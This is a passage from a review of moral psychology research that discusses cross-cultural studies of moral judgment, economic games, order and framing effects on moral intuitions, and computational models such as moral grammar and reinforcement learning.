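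A second set of stories gave different excuses for hitting someone. In every society, people judged the act much less harshly if the character was defending himself or needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. A sincere belief that hitting weak people toughens them up did not excuse the act in any society.

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016) doubts that words such as "bad" and "on purpose" are close enough in meaning across cultures to make the ratings comparable. He also notes that the Yasawans gave equally mild ratings to everything from theft to poisoning, and suggests they may have thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story took place among strangers, although nearly everyone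 on Yasawa knows everyone else. Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, and that the team had accepted this risk to compare many societies.

Sperber's suggestion about the scale can't be the whole explanation, because the same Yasawans accepted self-defense and necessity as excuses. But the study had only about 32 people per society, so about 16 heard the high-intent version of any one story and 16 heard the low-intent version. That is enough people to detect a very large effect of intent, but not to show that intent has no effect.

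In Yasawa, custom discourages people from speculating about what others are thinking. In 2019, Rita McNamara and colleagues found that Yasawans, unlike North Americans and Fijians of Indian descent, judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers first got Yasawans to think about thoughts, the order reversed. Yasawans evidently can use intent in moral judgments but give it little weight unless something draws their attention to it.

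### Self-driving cars and three clusters of countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected far more judgments than anyone before them. Their website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another group if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors:

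- the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status
- whether they were pedestrians or passengers
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When choosing between young and old characters, people spared the young about 74.5 percent of the time and the old 25.5 percent, a difference of 49 percentage points.

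The researchers then sorted 130 countries by their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. People in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for sparing women than people elsewhere, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. People in more unequal countries were more inclined to spare characters of high social status. Most of these differences are in how much weight people gave each consideration, since the same considerations mattered in all three clusters.

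The visitors were volunteers, and Awad and colleagues accept that they did not represent their countries. The size of the sample doesn't correct this, because adding more young men who like technology would only make the estimate of that group's views more precise. The answers still seem to reflect culture to some extent, because people in countries that are culturally closer to the United States on the World Values Survey also gave answers closer to the American ones (a correlation of 0.49).

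The second objection is that visitors had to choose between the two sides. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this made people appear to want unequal treatment. When participants could say that the car should treat both sides equally, most did so for age, sex and status.

The figure of 0.49 can't settle this dispute. It could mean that everyone leans towards the young, but it would also arise if 49 percent of people always spared the young and the other 51 percent ignored age, because 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745. Forced choices show which way a population leans, but not how many people think a car should consider age at all. Regulators need to know how many do. A German government commission, for instance, proposed in 2017 that self-driving cars should make no distinction by age.

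### Trolley cases in more than 40 countries

The same website also offered the switch, loop and footbridge cases. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analyzed answers from 70,000 people. In every country, support for the sacrifice was highest in the switch case and lowest in the footbridge case. Average support across countries was 81 percent for the switch, 72 percent for the loop and 51 percent for the footbridge. The footbridge figure is high, perhaps because about a third of the participants were young men with a college education.

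Although the order was the same everywhere, approval rates differed. People in China and Japan approved of sacrifice much less often than Americans did. But comparing these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States is among the most approving Western countries and China and Japan are among the least approving Eastern ones.

Sacrifice was also more popular in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily find new friends and partners (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 in the three cases). The researchers argue that people who approve of sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem for those who can't easily replace lost friends. People in countries with low mobility may really object more to sacrifice, or just be more careful about what they say. Caution seems less likely on a website where nobody they know will see the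 answer.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested what makes the footbridge case different. Greene and colleagues had reported in 2009 that Americans object more to a sacrifice that takes personal force, such as pushing, and that force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. Bago's group repeated those experiments in 45 countries and sorted the results by the Moral Machine's three clusters. The table gives a Bayes factor for the combined effect of force and intention. This factor is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't, and the researchers required it to be at least 10.

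| Cluster | Effect of personal force (d) | Bayes factor for the combined effect | People in the test of the combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.6 | 323 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 9.4 | 690 |
| Western | 0.29 | about 150 billion | 2,971 |

People in all three clusters objected more when the sacrifice required personal force. The combined effect was clear only in the West, but this doesn't show that it is absent elsewhere, because the researchers fell far short of their planned 1,800 people per cluster in two of the clusters.

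The shortage arose partly because they excluded 81 percent of the 27,502 people they recruited, most often for already knowing about trolley problems. When they included everyone, they found strong evidence for the combined effect in the Eastern cluster too, though not with a second set of dilemmas about a speedboat.

Bago and colleagues had also predicted that personal force and intention would matter more in collectivist cultures, which emphasize the group over the individual. They found no good evidence for this in their planned analyses. "Collectivism" may be too broad a label to explain differences in such specific judgments. The participants were mostly young, educated people with internet access, so the study can't show how people in small-scale societies judge these cases.

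### Immoral thoughts

Moral judgments can differ by religion within the same country. In 2001, Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin found that American Protestants judged a man who entertained thoughts of an affair more harshly than American Jews did. Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality of Mentality and Culture*, repeated the study with 833 people in five countries, after reviewers had approved the plan. Participants read about Mr. B, a married man who sometimes consciously entertains thoughts of sex with a colleague. They gave their impressions of him, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "Immoral thoughts are as bad as immoral actions."

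| Group | Impression of Mr. B (higher is better) | Thoughts are as bad as actions |
|---|---|---|
| Jews, United States | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Jews, Israel | 0.26 | 2.63 |
| Protestants, United States | −0.16 | 3.16 |
| Protestants, Brazil | −0.33 | 4.07 |
| Catholics, United States | −0.09 | 2.62 |
| Catholics, Ireland | 0.28 | 2.55 |
| Nonreligious, United States | 0.26 | 1.90 |
| Nonreligious, China | −0.18 | 2.75 |

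The original finding held up, with a difference of d = 0.66 between American Protestants and Jews. The two groups seem to differ mainly in how much moral weight they give to thoughts. In the 2001 study, the belief that thoughts matter morally in themselves explained most of the gap. Beliefs about whether people can control their thoughts, and whether thoughts lead to action, explained only part of it. Such beliefs could contribute because someone who thinks that fantasies tend to lead to affairs has a practical reason to condemn them.

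Wormley and colleagues think that this belief also helps explain differences between countries, but their averages don't fit that explanation very well. Israeli and American Jews differed on the general statement but had almost the same opinion of Mr. B. Irish and American Catholics agreed on the statement but differed about him. The questions also failed the test of measurement invariance, so the comparisons between countries are less reliable than the one between American Protestants and Jews.

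### Three games with a stake of 100

All these verdicts cost nothing to give, unlike choices in economic games. With a stake of 100, purely self-interested players would behave as follows in the three main games:

- **Dictator game:** The player gives the stranger nothing.
- **Ultimatum game:** The stranger accepts anything above zero, because refusing would leave both with nothing. A proposer who expects this offers 1.
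- **Public goods game:** Four players each get 100 and can put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each unit a player puts in returns only 0.4 to that player, so a self-interested player puts in nothing.

In the public goods game, four players start with 100 each and choose how much to put into a shared pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among them. Four self-interested players put in nothing and end up with 100 each, while four who put in everything get 160 each. But a player who keeps everything while the other three put in all they have gets 100 + (300 × 1.6) / 4 = 220.

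Suppose strangers play the ultimatum game with 100 units to split, and responders always accept 50, accept 40 nine times in ten, and accept 20 half the time. The proposer can expect to keep 50 by offering 50, 0.9 × 60 = 54 by offering 40, and 0.5 × 80 = 40 by offering 20. Of these three offers, a proposer who wants only to maximize their own expected share should choose 40, which is close to what students in rich countries offer on average.

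### Offers in fifteen small-scale societies

In 2001, Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists reported the results of ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26 percent of the stake among the Machiguenga, farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58 percent in the whaling village of Lamalera in Indonesia. People did not behave as pure self-interest predicts in any of the societies.

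Refusals varied just as much. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, however low. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. In these societies, accepting a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt, so a generous offer from a stranger may have looked like a burden. The Lamalera offers also fit local life, since whalers there hunt in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules.

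Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where they benefited more from cooperating in their daily work. In a second project, published in 2010, Henrich's team measured market integration by the share of food that households bought, and recorded people's religion. Their statistical model predicted that offers would be about 23 percentage points higher in the dictator game and 20 points higher in the ultimatum game in a society that buys all its food and follows a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, than in one that buys no food and has a local religion.

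Henrich argues that markets and world religions spread norms for dealing fairly with strangers, which large societies need. But the evidence is a correlation across 15 populations that differ in many other ways. For example, people who buy their food are also more used to exchanging money with strangers, so an anonymous game for cash may simply seem less odd to them.

Children's behavior suggests that some parts of fairness are more widespread than others. In 2015, Peter Blake and colleagues let pairs of children in seven societies accept or refuse unequal shares of candy. Children in all seven came to refuse shares that left them with less than their partner. Older children in only three of the societies (the United States, Canada and Uganda) also refused shares that left them with more.

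### Punishing people who contribute

In many public goods experiments, players can pay to reduce another player's earnings. People usually punish those who contribute little, and this keeps contributions high. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found that this pattern doesn't hold everywhere. They ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target.

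Students in every city studied punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, many also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. The researchers called this antisocial punishment, and it was rare in places such as Boston, Melbourne and Copenhagen. When punishment was allowed, students in Boston contributed an average of 90 percent of their tokens, compared with 29 percent in Athens.

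Some of this punishment was probably revenge, since players who contribute little may suspect that the high contributors punished them in earlier rounds. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and where more people think it acceptable to dodge taxes or fares. All the participants were students, which makes the cities easier to compare, but the results are weak evidence about the rest of each country. The results also don't show that people in Athens think contributing is wrong, since they may agree that people should contribute and still resent being punished by a stranger.

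### Whether the games measure fairness

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, object that results may differ because people interpret the games differently, not because they have different moral psychologies. A player who is given money might see it as a windfall to share, a payment for taking part, or a gift that creates a debt, so two players can follow the same principle of fairness and make very different offers.

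There is good evidence that how people interpret an economic game affects how they play it. When the Orma, herders in Kenya, heard the rules of the public goods game, they called it the "harambee" game, after the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. In 2007, Lee Cronk had Maasai men in Kenya play a game in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. Some of the men heard that it was an *osotua* game, after a Maasai relationship in which partners ask only for what they need and give what they can. In these games, both players sent less money than in the games without that label, although the payoffs were the same.

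Such customs are part of how cultures differ, so the results still have value despite the objection. But because of these customs, a group's average offer doesn't measure how fair its people are. Hadza foragers, for example, share meat widely, but in the 2001 study they made low offers and often refused low offers from others.

Within a community, people's choices in games also poorly predict how much they share in daily life. In 2008, Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking compared what Tsimane villagers in Bolivia gave in games with how much they shared food, worked for others and contributed to a feast, and found no robust correlations. In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martínez reached a similar conclusion about games and helping behavior in Britain.

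Economic games predict behavior outside the game better when they resemble that behavior. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage shared forests. Forests were healthier in groups where more members contributed in a public goods game on the condition that others did too. Managing a shared forest has much the same structure as a public goods game, while giving food to a cousin does not.

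### Larger samples and lost wallets

In 2018, Armin Falk and colleagues published a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that measured altruism, trust, and willingness to return favors or punish unfairness. Countries differed substantially, but people within the same country differed even more, so where someone lives is a poor guide to how generous they are.

Alain Cohn and colleagues tested honesty without telling people they were in an experiment. They handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries and recorded whether the staff emailed the owner. Staff emailed the owners of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money, and money raised the rate in nearly every country. Overall rates ranged from under 20 percent to over 70 percent across countries, and China was near the bottom.

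In 2023, researchers repeated the experiment in China and also checked what had happened to the wallets. As before, few people had emailed the owner, but most of the wallets were still there because staff had kept them for the owner to collect.

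## Whether order, framing and expertise effects discredit moral intuitions

When two cultures judge an act differently, they may hold different values or believe different facts. Neither explains why one person would condemn an act after reading one story but approve of it after reading another, when nothing about the act has changed. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that moral intuitions are not to be trusted:

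1. Moral intuitions shift with morally irrelevant factors, such as the order in which people read stories.
2. A source of beliefs that shifts with irrelevant factors is unreliable.
3. So moral intuitions do not justify moral beliefs.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the best-known defender of this argument, draws a weaker conclusion. According to *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014), he holds that intuitions do not justify moral beliefs without support from other beliefs. The argument doesn't require knowing which moral judgments are true, because if a person would call the same act wrong when the cases come in one order and permissible when they come in the other, one of those verdicts must be mistaken.

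### Order and wording

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, had people resolve dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half read versions worded in terms of killing and half in terms of saving, and this strongly influenced their answers even though the outcomes were identical. In a second study, the order of the dilemmas affected answers when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but had no major effect in two other series.

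The most famous wording effect comes from a problem Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One program will save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of people chose the first program, but only 22 percent chose it when the description said 400 people would die.

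In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined 146 framing experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.50. Trim and fill, a correction for missing studies, reduced this to d = 0.22, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28. The same method reduced the effect of incidental disgust to about zero. The framing effect is therefore probably real, but smaller than the uncorrected average. About 85 percent of the estimates came from the disease problem or a close variant, so the average is less informative about other moral questions.

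Studies in which smells and dirty desks seemed to influence moral judgments used to count as further evidence for the first premise. But as a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out, framing effects have replicated and these priming effects have not, so the premise now depends mainly on the effects of order and wording.

### Whether philosophers do better

One reply is that these experiments mostly tested people without training in philosophy. Nobody distrusts mathematics because untrained people make mistakes in it, and professional philosophers might be immune to framing effects when they judge moral cases.

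In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of the cases influenced philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of other academics. It also affected which principles philosophers accepted. Of those who read switch-type cases first, 62 percent agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46 percent of those who read footbridge-type cases first.

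For their second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated throwing a switch and one other way of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: pushing a man in front of it, or dropping him through a trapdoor with a lever. These are the average ratings for both groups together, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad):

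| Case | Rated first | Rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People who read about throwing the switch first judged it slightly good, while people who had just read about pushing or dropping someone judged it slightly bad. The effect was not reliably smaller among philosophers, nor was it smaller among those who specialized in ethics or said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems. Half the participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but order affected them just as much.

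Wording affected philosophers too. In problems like the one about the disease, 79 percent of them chose the risky program when the options mentioned deaths and 32 percent when they mentioned people saved, compared with 83 and 43 percent of the other academics. David Mandel has suggested that such choices may be reasonable, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. But philosophers who know the problem should realize the numbers are exact, and they showed the effect too. The earlier finding about principles did not recur, so there is better evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases than that it changes their theories.

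In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five biases, looking for ones that experts might resist. In one story, Carl can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Some participants read that the swimmers would be saved as a result, others that the fisherman would be killed. The wording significantly affected only the laypeople, while a version of the disease problem affected both groups. Across all five biases, the philosophers' judgments shifted somewhat less than the laypeople's, but the difference was not significant. Wiegmann also accepted that the result for the shark story would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

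Philosophers may therefore have a small advantage on some questions, but Horvath and Wiegmann point out that only testing can show which ones. It is perhaps unsurprising that the advantage is small, since philosophers who misjudge a trolley problem aren't corrected the way chess players are when they misjudge a position and soon lose the game.

### How many verdicts depend on order

Moral intuitions can shift with order and wording and still be reliable, just as a thermometer is still useful if its reading changes slightly in bright light. Whether these effects make intuitions unreliable therefore depends on their size, which Demaree-Cotton tried to estimate. She collected results from experiments on order and wording, took the difference in approval between the two versions of each, and treated it as the share of people whose verdict depended on the version they read. The average was 20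 percent among the significant effects, so she concluded that about 80 percent of verdicts would have been the same either way. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45 percent chance of error is too high for a belief to be justified, but Demaree-Cotton thought 20 percent was probably acceptable.

The difference in approval between two groups gives only the minimum share of people whose verdict depends on order. Suppose 60 percent of people approve of an act in one order and 75 percent in the other. If everyone who changes does so in the same direction, 15 percent of people have a verdict that depends on order. But some people might approve only in the first order and others only in the second, and these changes would partly cancel out. At least 35 percent must approve in both orders, because 60 + 75 − 100 = 35. If exactly 35 percent do, 25 percent approve only in the first order and 40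 percent only in the second, so 65 percent have a verdict that depends on order.

If a and b are the two approval rates, the share of people whose verdict depends on order is at least |a − b| and at most the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. These are the limits for some of the results that Demaree-Cotton collected:

| Judgment | Agree in each order | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating a friend is worse than cheating a stranger | 88%, 66% | 22% | 46% |
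| Throwing the switch is acceptable | 94%, 78% | 16% | 28% |
| One should not throw the switch (another study) | 32%, 68% | 36% | 100% |
| Pushing the man is acceptable | 46%, 48% | 2% | 94% |

The last result showed no significant order effect, but nearly everyone's verdict could still depend on order if two large groups reacted in opposite ways. That is unlikely, but these data cannot establish that 80 percent of verdicts are unaffected. McDonald and colleagues make a similar criticism. To find out how many verdicts are affected, researchers have to give the same people both versions, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They concluded that their results strengthened the case against some moral judgments.

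Testing people twice creates another problem, because they may change their answers even when the order stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six sacrificial dilemmas and then judge them again in the same order about a week later. On average, 14 percent of people reversed their verdict on a given dilemma. Only about a fifth of these reversals came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas. Some verdicts that seem to depend on order may therefore just be unstable, which is also a reason to doubt their reliability.

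Disagreement is also evidence of error, even without order effects. In the example with approval rates of 60 and 75 percent, suppose that only one verdict is correct. If it is approval, 40 percent of people are wrong in one order and 25 percent in the other, an average of 32.5 percent. If it is disapproval, the average is 67.5 percent. So at least about a third of the verdicts are wrong, and the same would be true if 67.5 percent approved in both orders. Order effects add a reason for each person to doubt their own verdict, because they might have reached the opposite one if they had read the stories in a different order.

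Joshua Knobe argued in 2021 that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across situations and demographic groups, partly on the grounds that many early reports of instability had failed to replicate. His claim is compatible with sizable order effects if the contrast between cases is what stays stable. In the boxcar study, people rated pushing worse than throwing the switch in both orders, and Awad and colleagues found the same ranking of trolley cases in all 42 countries. We can therefore be fairly confident that most people see pushing as worse than throwing the switch, but much less confident about how many will call throwing the switch wrong.

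Most of these experiments also use cases that people find puzzling. Demaree-Cotton expects firmly held views, such as that torturing a child is wrong, to be much harder to shift. But she notes that everyday judgments may be exposed to several irrelevant factors at once. If three such factors each independently determined 20 percent of verdicts, about 49 percent (1 − 0.8³) would depend on at least one of them, though nobody knows whether the factors combine this way.

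People can correct some of their inconsistencies. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people rated pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They rated the two cases differently in 62 percent of the pairs, though the average difference was only about one point. They completely removed about half of these inconsistencies when they saw the two cases again on one screen, compared with 38 percent when they saw them again separately. This supports Sinnott-Armstrong's weaker conclusion, since comparing cases is a way to check an intuition against other beliefs.

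But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and comparing cases can itself change people's judgments. *Moral preference reversals* describes experiments in which people who judged the acts separately rated killing someone directly to save many as worse than killing someone indirectly to save a few. The ranking reversed when they saw the two acts side by side, but this does not show which ranking is right.

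### The case against deontological intuitions

Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer use a similar argument more selectively, to discredit deontological intuitions and support utilitarian ones. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, give a version based on a reconstruction by the philosopher Selim Berker, which Greene accepted:

1. The emotional processes behind deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is personal, such as a push, or impersonal, such as the throw of a switch.
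2. Whether a harm is personal in this sense is morally irrelevant.
3. So deontological intuitions have no genuine moral force.

Singer adds that we evolved an aversion to shoving and hitting, but not to throwing switches, because for most of human history people could only harm each other at close range. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing someone is ancient or modern.

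Berker objected in 2009 that the argument depends entirely on its second premise, which is a moral claim that no brain scan can show to be true. Anyone who accepts that premise already has a reason to discount the aversion to pushing, whichever part of the brain produces it, while those who reject it will see the brain data as showing only how people detect something that matters.

Greene replied that he does need a moral premise, but that science can show what people's judgments respond to, which they may not know. This is a good reply, since a study showing that juries punish Black defendants more harshly is important even though it also needs the premise that race is irrelevant. But Greene's reply only defends experiments that vary personal force while keeping everything else the same. These don't require a scanner, so the reply doesn't answer Berker's point about the brain data.

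The moral premise is also less secure than Greene needs. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether helping several people by harming one is better, worse or the same if the harm is personal and face-to-face. About 60 percent said it was the same. Most of the rest said personal harm was better, the opposite of what their reactions to pushing would suggest. The answers also depended on which case the philosophers had read. Thirty-two percent of those who read about the trapdoor said personal harm was better, compared with 22 percent of those who read about the push. If shifting with irrelevant factors discredits a moral judgment, it should also count against judgments about which factors are irrelevant.

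Even if personal force is morally irrelevant, it explains only part of the contrast between the cases. Averaged over both orders, the ratings in the boxcar study were 5.3 for pushing, 4.5 for dropping and 3.7 for throwing the switch. Replacing the push with a lever that drops the man removed half of the 1.6-point difference between pushing and throwing the switch. The rest may reflect the fact that the dropped man's body stops the boxcar, which makes his death a means of saving the others. Many deontologists think this matters morally, and calling it irrelevant would assume what Greene is trying to prove. The same is true of the difference between acts and omissions. Other deontological judgments, such as the judgment that people should keep their promises, need not involve personal force.

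The argument also does not show which trolley verdict is mistaken. If personal force is irrelevant, people may be too reluctant to push or too willing to throw the switch. Greene acknowledges this and now concludes only that an irrelevant factor makes verdicts on trolley problems somewhat unreliable.

He then argues for utilitarian verdicts by comparing the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well for familiar scenes, but unfamiliar moral problems such as climate change call for the manual mode, which is conscious reasoning. Since his dual-process theory attributes utilitarian judgments to reasoning, he concludes that we should trust them more when a problem is unfamiliar.

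But the evidence for that part of the theory is weak. In the experiments by Ng and colleagues, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, not to consequences. Bammel (2024), in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, adds that Greene's theory assumes the brain has two separate systems, which conflicts with the view that it is a single interconnected network. A person could also accept that unfamiliar problems call for careful thought and still reach deontological conclusions about them.

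### Whether utilitarian intuitions would survive

If sensitivity to irrelevant factors discredits an intuition, utilitarian verdicts do badly. In the boxcar study, order changed ratings of throwing the switch by 1.0 point (d = 0.62) but ratings of pushing by only 0.3 points (d = 0.18). By this test, the utilitarian verdict on the switch is less reliable than the deontological verdict on pushing. The disease problem also shows that people can be inconsistent when they compare numbers of lives, as utilitarian judgments require.

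Discrediting the aversion to pushing someone in front of a trolley removes an objection to utilitarianism but gives no reason to believe it. Utilitarians can say that their theory doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about trolleys, but it still needs moral starting points, such as that suffering is bad and that everyone's suffering counts equally.

In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that evolution cannot easily explain the belief that everyone counts equally, because natural selection should favor caring more about oneself and one's relatives. They concluded that this belief comes from reason and that the evolutionary argument does not discredit it. They may be right about impartiality, but a utilitarian also has to believe that suffering is bad. Guy Kahane had pointed out a year earlier that evolution explains this belief at least as easily as it explains the aversion to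 pushing, since animals that did not mind pain would have been less likely to survive.

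## Computational models of moral judgment

Order and framing effects show that a verdict can change when the act does not, but they don't show the steps that lead from a story to a verdict. A computational model specifies those steps precisely enough to carry out on paper. The verbal theory that people object to harming someone as a means predicts less approval of the loop case than of the switch case, but a gap of 2 percentage points would confirm it as well as a gap of 40. A model that predicts a number for each case, including untested ones, can also be wrong about the size of the gap.

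The models in this section calculate a verdict from a description of the case. Process dissociation and the CNI model also use equations, but only to summarize answers people have already given. Malle's path model puts questions in order without attaching numbers to them.

### Moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, compares moral judgment to language. Speakers can immediately tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail (2017) holds that moral judgment is likewise an unconscious computation, largely innate and inaccessible to introspection. If so, people who condemn Julie and Mark without being able to say why may still be following a rule.

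The grammar takes a description of what someone did and sorts its parts into the agent's end, the means to that end, and side effects. In the footbridge case, the events form a single chain in which the push makes the trolley hit the man, which stops the trolley and saves the five. In the switch case, the chain splits because turning the trolley saves the five and separately kills the workman, so his death is a side effect.

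The grammar then applies rules much like those of criminal law. In a 2011 book, Mikhail includes prohibitions of homicide and of battery, the legal term for harmful contact without consent. The rules forbid battery as a means to an end, but can permit it as a side effect if the good outweighs the harm and there is no better way to achieve that good. Anything the rules don't forbid is allowed.

Stories rarely state what the agent intended, so people have to infer it. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. Observers may blame the agent more if the agent meant to hit the person than if the agent only wanted to answer a question, although the movement and the injury are the same.

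The trolley survey in 42 countries supports the grammar only in part. As the grammar predicts, people everywhere preferred the switch to the footbridge. In the loop case, the trolley must strike the man for the five to survive, so the grammar should class it with the footbridge. But average support for the loop was much closer to support for the switch. A defender could count the push as an additional battery, but would then have to say how much each battery counts in the judgment. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, makes the related criticism that the grammar doesn't explain how the brain assigns values to acts and outcomes or combines them into a verdict.

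### Reinforcement learning

Cushman (2013) and Crockett both fill this gap with a distinction from machine learning. Model-based planning uses a causal map of the world to predict what each action will lead to, and chooses the action with the best outcome. Model-free learning stores one value for each action in a given situation and adjusts it after each experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

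In Cushman's example, an action with a value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0. With a learning rate of about 0.3, its value rises to 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or about 1.5. The learner keeps this number but no record of why the action was good. That is why a rat trained to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing even when completely full.

Cushman proposes that model-free values produce deontological judgments and planning produces utilitarian ones. Both processes involve feelings and information processing, so his theory doesn't have to divide the mind into emotion and reason as Greene's did.

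It also explains why someone might be reluctant to perform a harmless pretend stabbing. Suppose a person has seen three knife attacks, perhaps on film, and each outcome was worth −10. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of the action falls from 0 to −3, then −5.1, then −6.6. An experimenter then hands them a rubber knife and asks them to draw it across a man's throat. Planning predicts no injury, so it gives the action a value of 0. But the stored, habitual value is still −6.6, because being told that the knife is rubber doesn't change it.

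In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested how 108 people responded physically to pretend harm. Some performed five such acts on an experimenter or a doll, such as firing a replica gun in the experimenter's face and drawing a rubber knife across his throat. Others watched someone else perform them, and a third group made similar but innocent movements, such as slicing a cardboard loaf. The researchers measured resistance to blood flow, which rises when blood vessels tighten under stress. Just before the action, it had risen by an average of 75 units in people about to perform a harm, 34 in those about to watch one, and 29 in those about to make an innocent movement.

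If people had only been imagining an injury, watching the actions should have been as stressful as performing them. However, performers and watchers reported similar increases in negative feelings, and only one participant declined to perform the actions. The researchers also lost the physiological data of 33 people because of equipment problems and other errors.

Feeling averse to performing an action is different from judging it morally wrong. To examine how the two are related, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, asked people how upset they would be by doing harmless things like stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife, and by seeing someone in pain. The table shows how strongly each reaction correlated with condemning the harm in sacrificial dilemmas.

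| Participants | Aversion to the act | Aversion to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 93, who had judged the dilemmas 2–3 years earlier | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 146, half answering about acts and half about outcomes | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Cushman describes aversion to outcomes as a weak predictor at best, but in the largest of these experiments it predicted as well as aversion to acts did.

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, points out that we find many actions aversive without thinking them wrong. An actor who hates using the stage knife, for example, doesn't believe that the play is immoral. The theory therefore needs something more to explain how aversion becomes condemnation. Ayars also found little evidence for one of the theory's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge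 differently. The theory predicts, for instance, that someone who has spent years shoving opponents in a sport will mind the footbridge case less than other people, all else equal.

The theory also has to explain why harm as a means seems worse than harm as a side effect. Cushman suggests that "harm a person" can acquire a negative value as a step in a plan, which Ayars considers an unsupported assumption. Crockett proposes that people stop thinking through a branch of a plan when they reach something terrible. If each life counts as 1, diverting the trolley onto a side track and dropping a man through a trapdoor to stop it both have a value of 5 − 1 = 4. In the side-track case, the man's death is on its own branch, so ignoring that branch leaves a value of 5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so ignoring that branch removes both and leaves 0.

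This explanation is ingenious, but Crockett applies it to a pattern that was already known. It also implies that people approve of pulling the switch partly because they overlook the man on the side track. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who approve think about him less than those who disapprove.

### Inferring intentions by inverse planning

A planner works out what to do from a set of goals. An observer can reverse this process and infer people's goals from what they did. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) use this kind of inference to calculate moral judgments. Their model takes as input the layout of the trolley tracks, where each person is standing, and the observer's prior beliefs about what the agent might value.

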